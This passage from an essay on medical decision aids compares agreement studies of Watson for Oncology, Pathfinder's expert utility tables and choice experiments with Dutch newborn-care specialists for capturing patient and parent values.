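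Studies of Watson had mostly measured its agreement with oncologists. Di Nucci and colleagues cite an Indian study in which it agreed with them on 96 per cent of lung cancers and 81 per cent of colon cancers, and a Thai study with 83 per cent agreement overall. Both counted a case as agreement if the oncologists' choice was in either of Watson's top two groups. The Thai researchers attributed some of the disagreement to local doctors' preference for guidelines from outside the United States. Agreement with oncologists, however high, could not show whether the patients would have chosen survival as the goal.

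Language models come closer to what McDougall wanted, because a patient can tell them what matters to her. In Basu's experiment, stating these values changed the advice, usually in the right direction. But the patient cannot see how much weight the model gave her statement, or correct the weight if it was too low.

### Reading a utility and inferring one

A pathologist who objected to one of Pathfinder's utilities could replace it and see which recommendations changed, or fill the whole utility table with a patient's answers. The drawbacks were that the table held one expert's values and that people give unreliable answers to questions about imaginary gambles.

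The questions in a choice experiment are easier to answer than direct questions about utilities. Specialists in newborn care often decide whether to advise an operation, but they hardly ever have to state what risk of death would be as bad as a disability. Collecting responses to 35 cases from each of 62 people also captures a far wider range of opinion than spending 60 hours with one man. Choices can also reveal priorities that people would be unwilling to admit. If the Dutch specialists had advised surgery more readily for girls than for boys, the experiment might have detected it, but no doctor would have put such a preference into a table of utilities.

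The result, however, is a prediction of what experts would do. A figure of 50 per cent from the Dutch model may reflect specialists who are all torn, or a split between half who are firmly for surgery and half who are firmly against it, and these would mean very different things to a parent. Parents also cannot replace the experts' values with their own, because the model summarises the experts' decisions and contains no separate utilities to change. If the model predicts surgery with 95 per cent probability for a baby whose parents want it, the prediction would fall only to 84 per cent had the same parents wanted comfort care. The model gives parents' wishes only as much weight as the specialists did.

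A builder can use both methods. Pathfinder's builders could have shown Nathwani a few dozen constructed biopsies, told him the probability of each disease, and asked which diagnosis he would want made if he were the patient. Because the probabilities would have been fixed, any conflict between his choices and his stated utilities would have shown which utilities to ask him about again.
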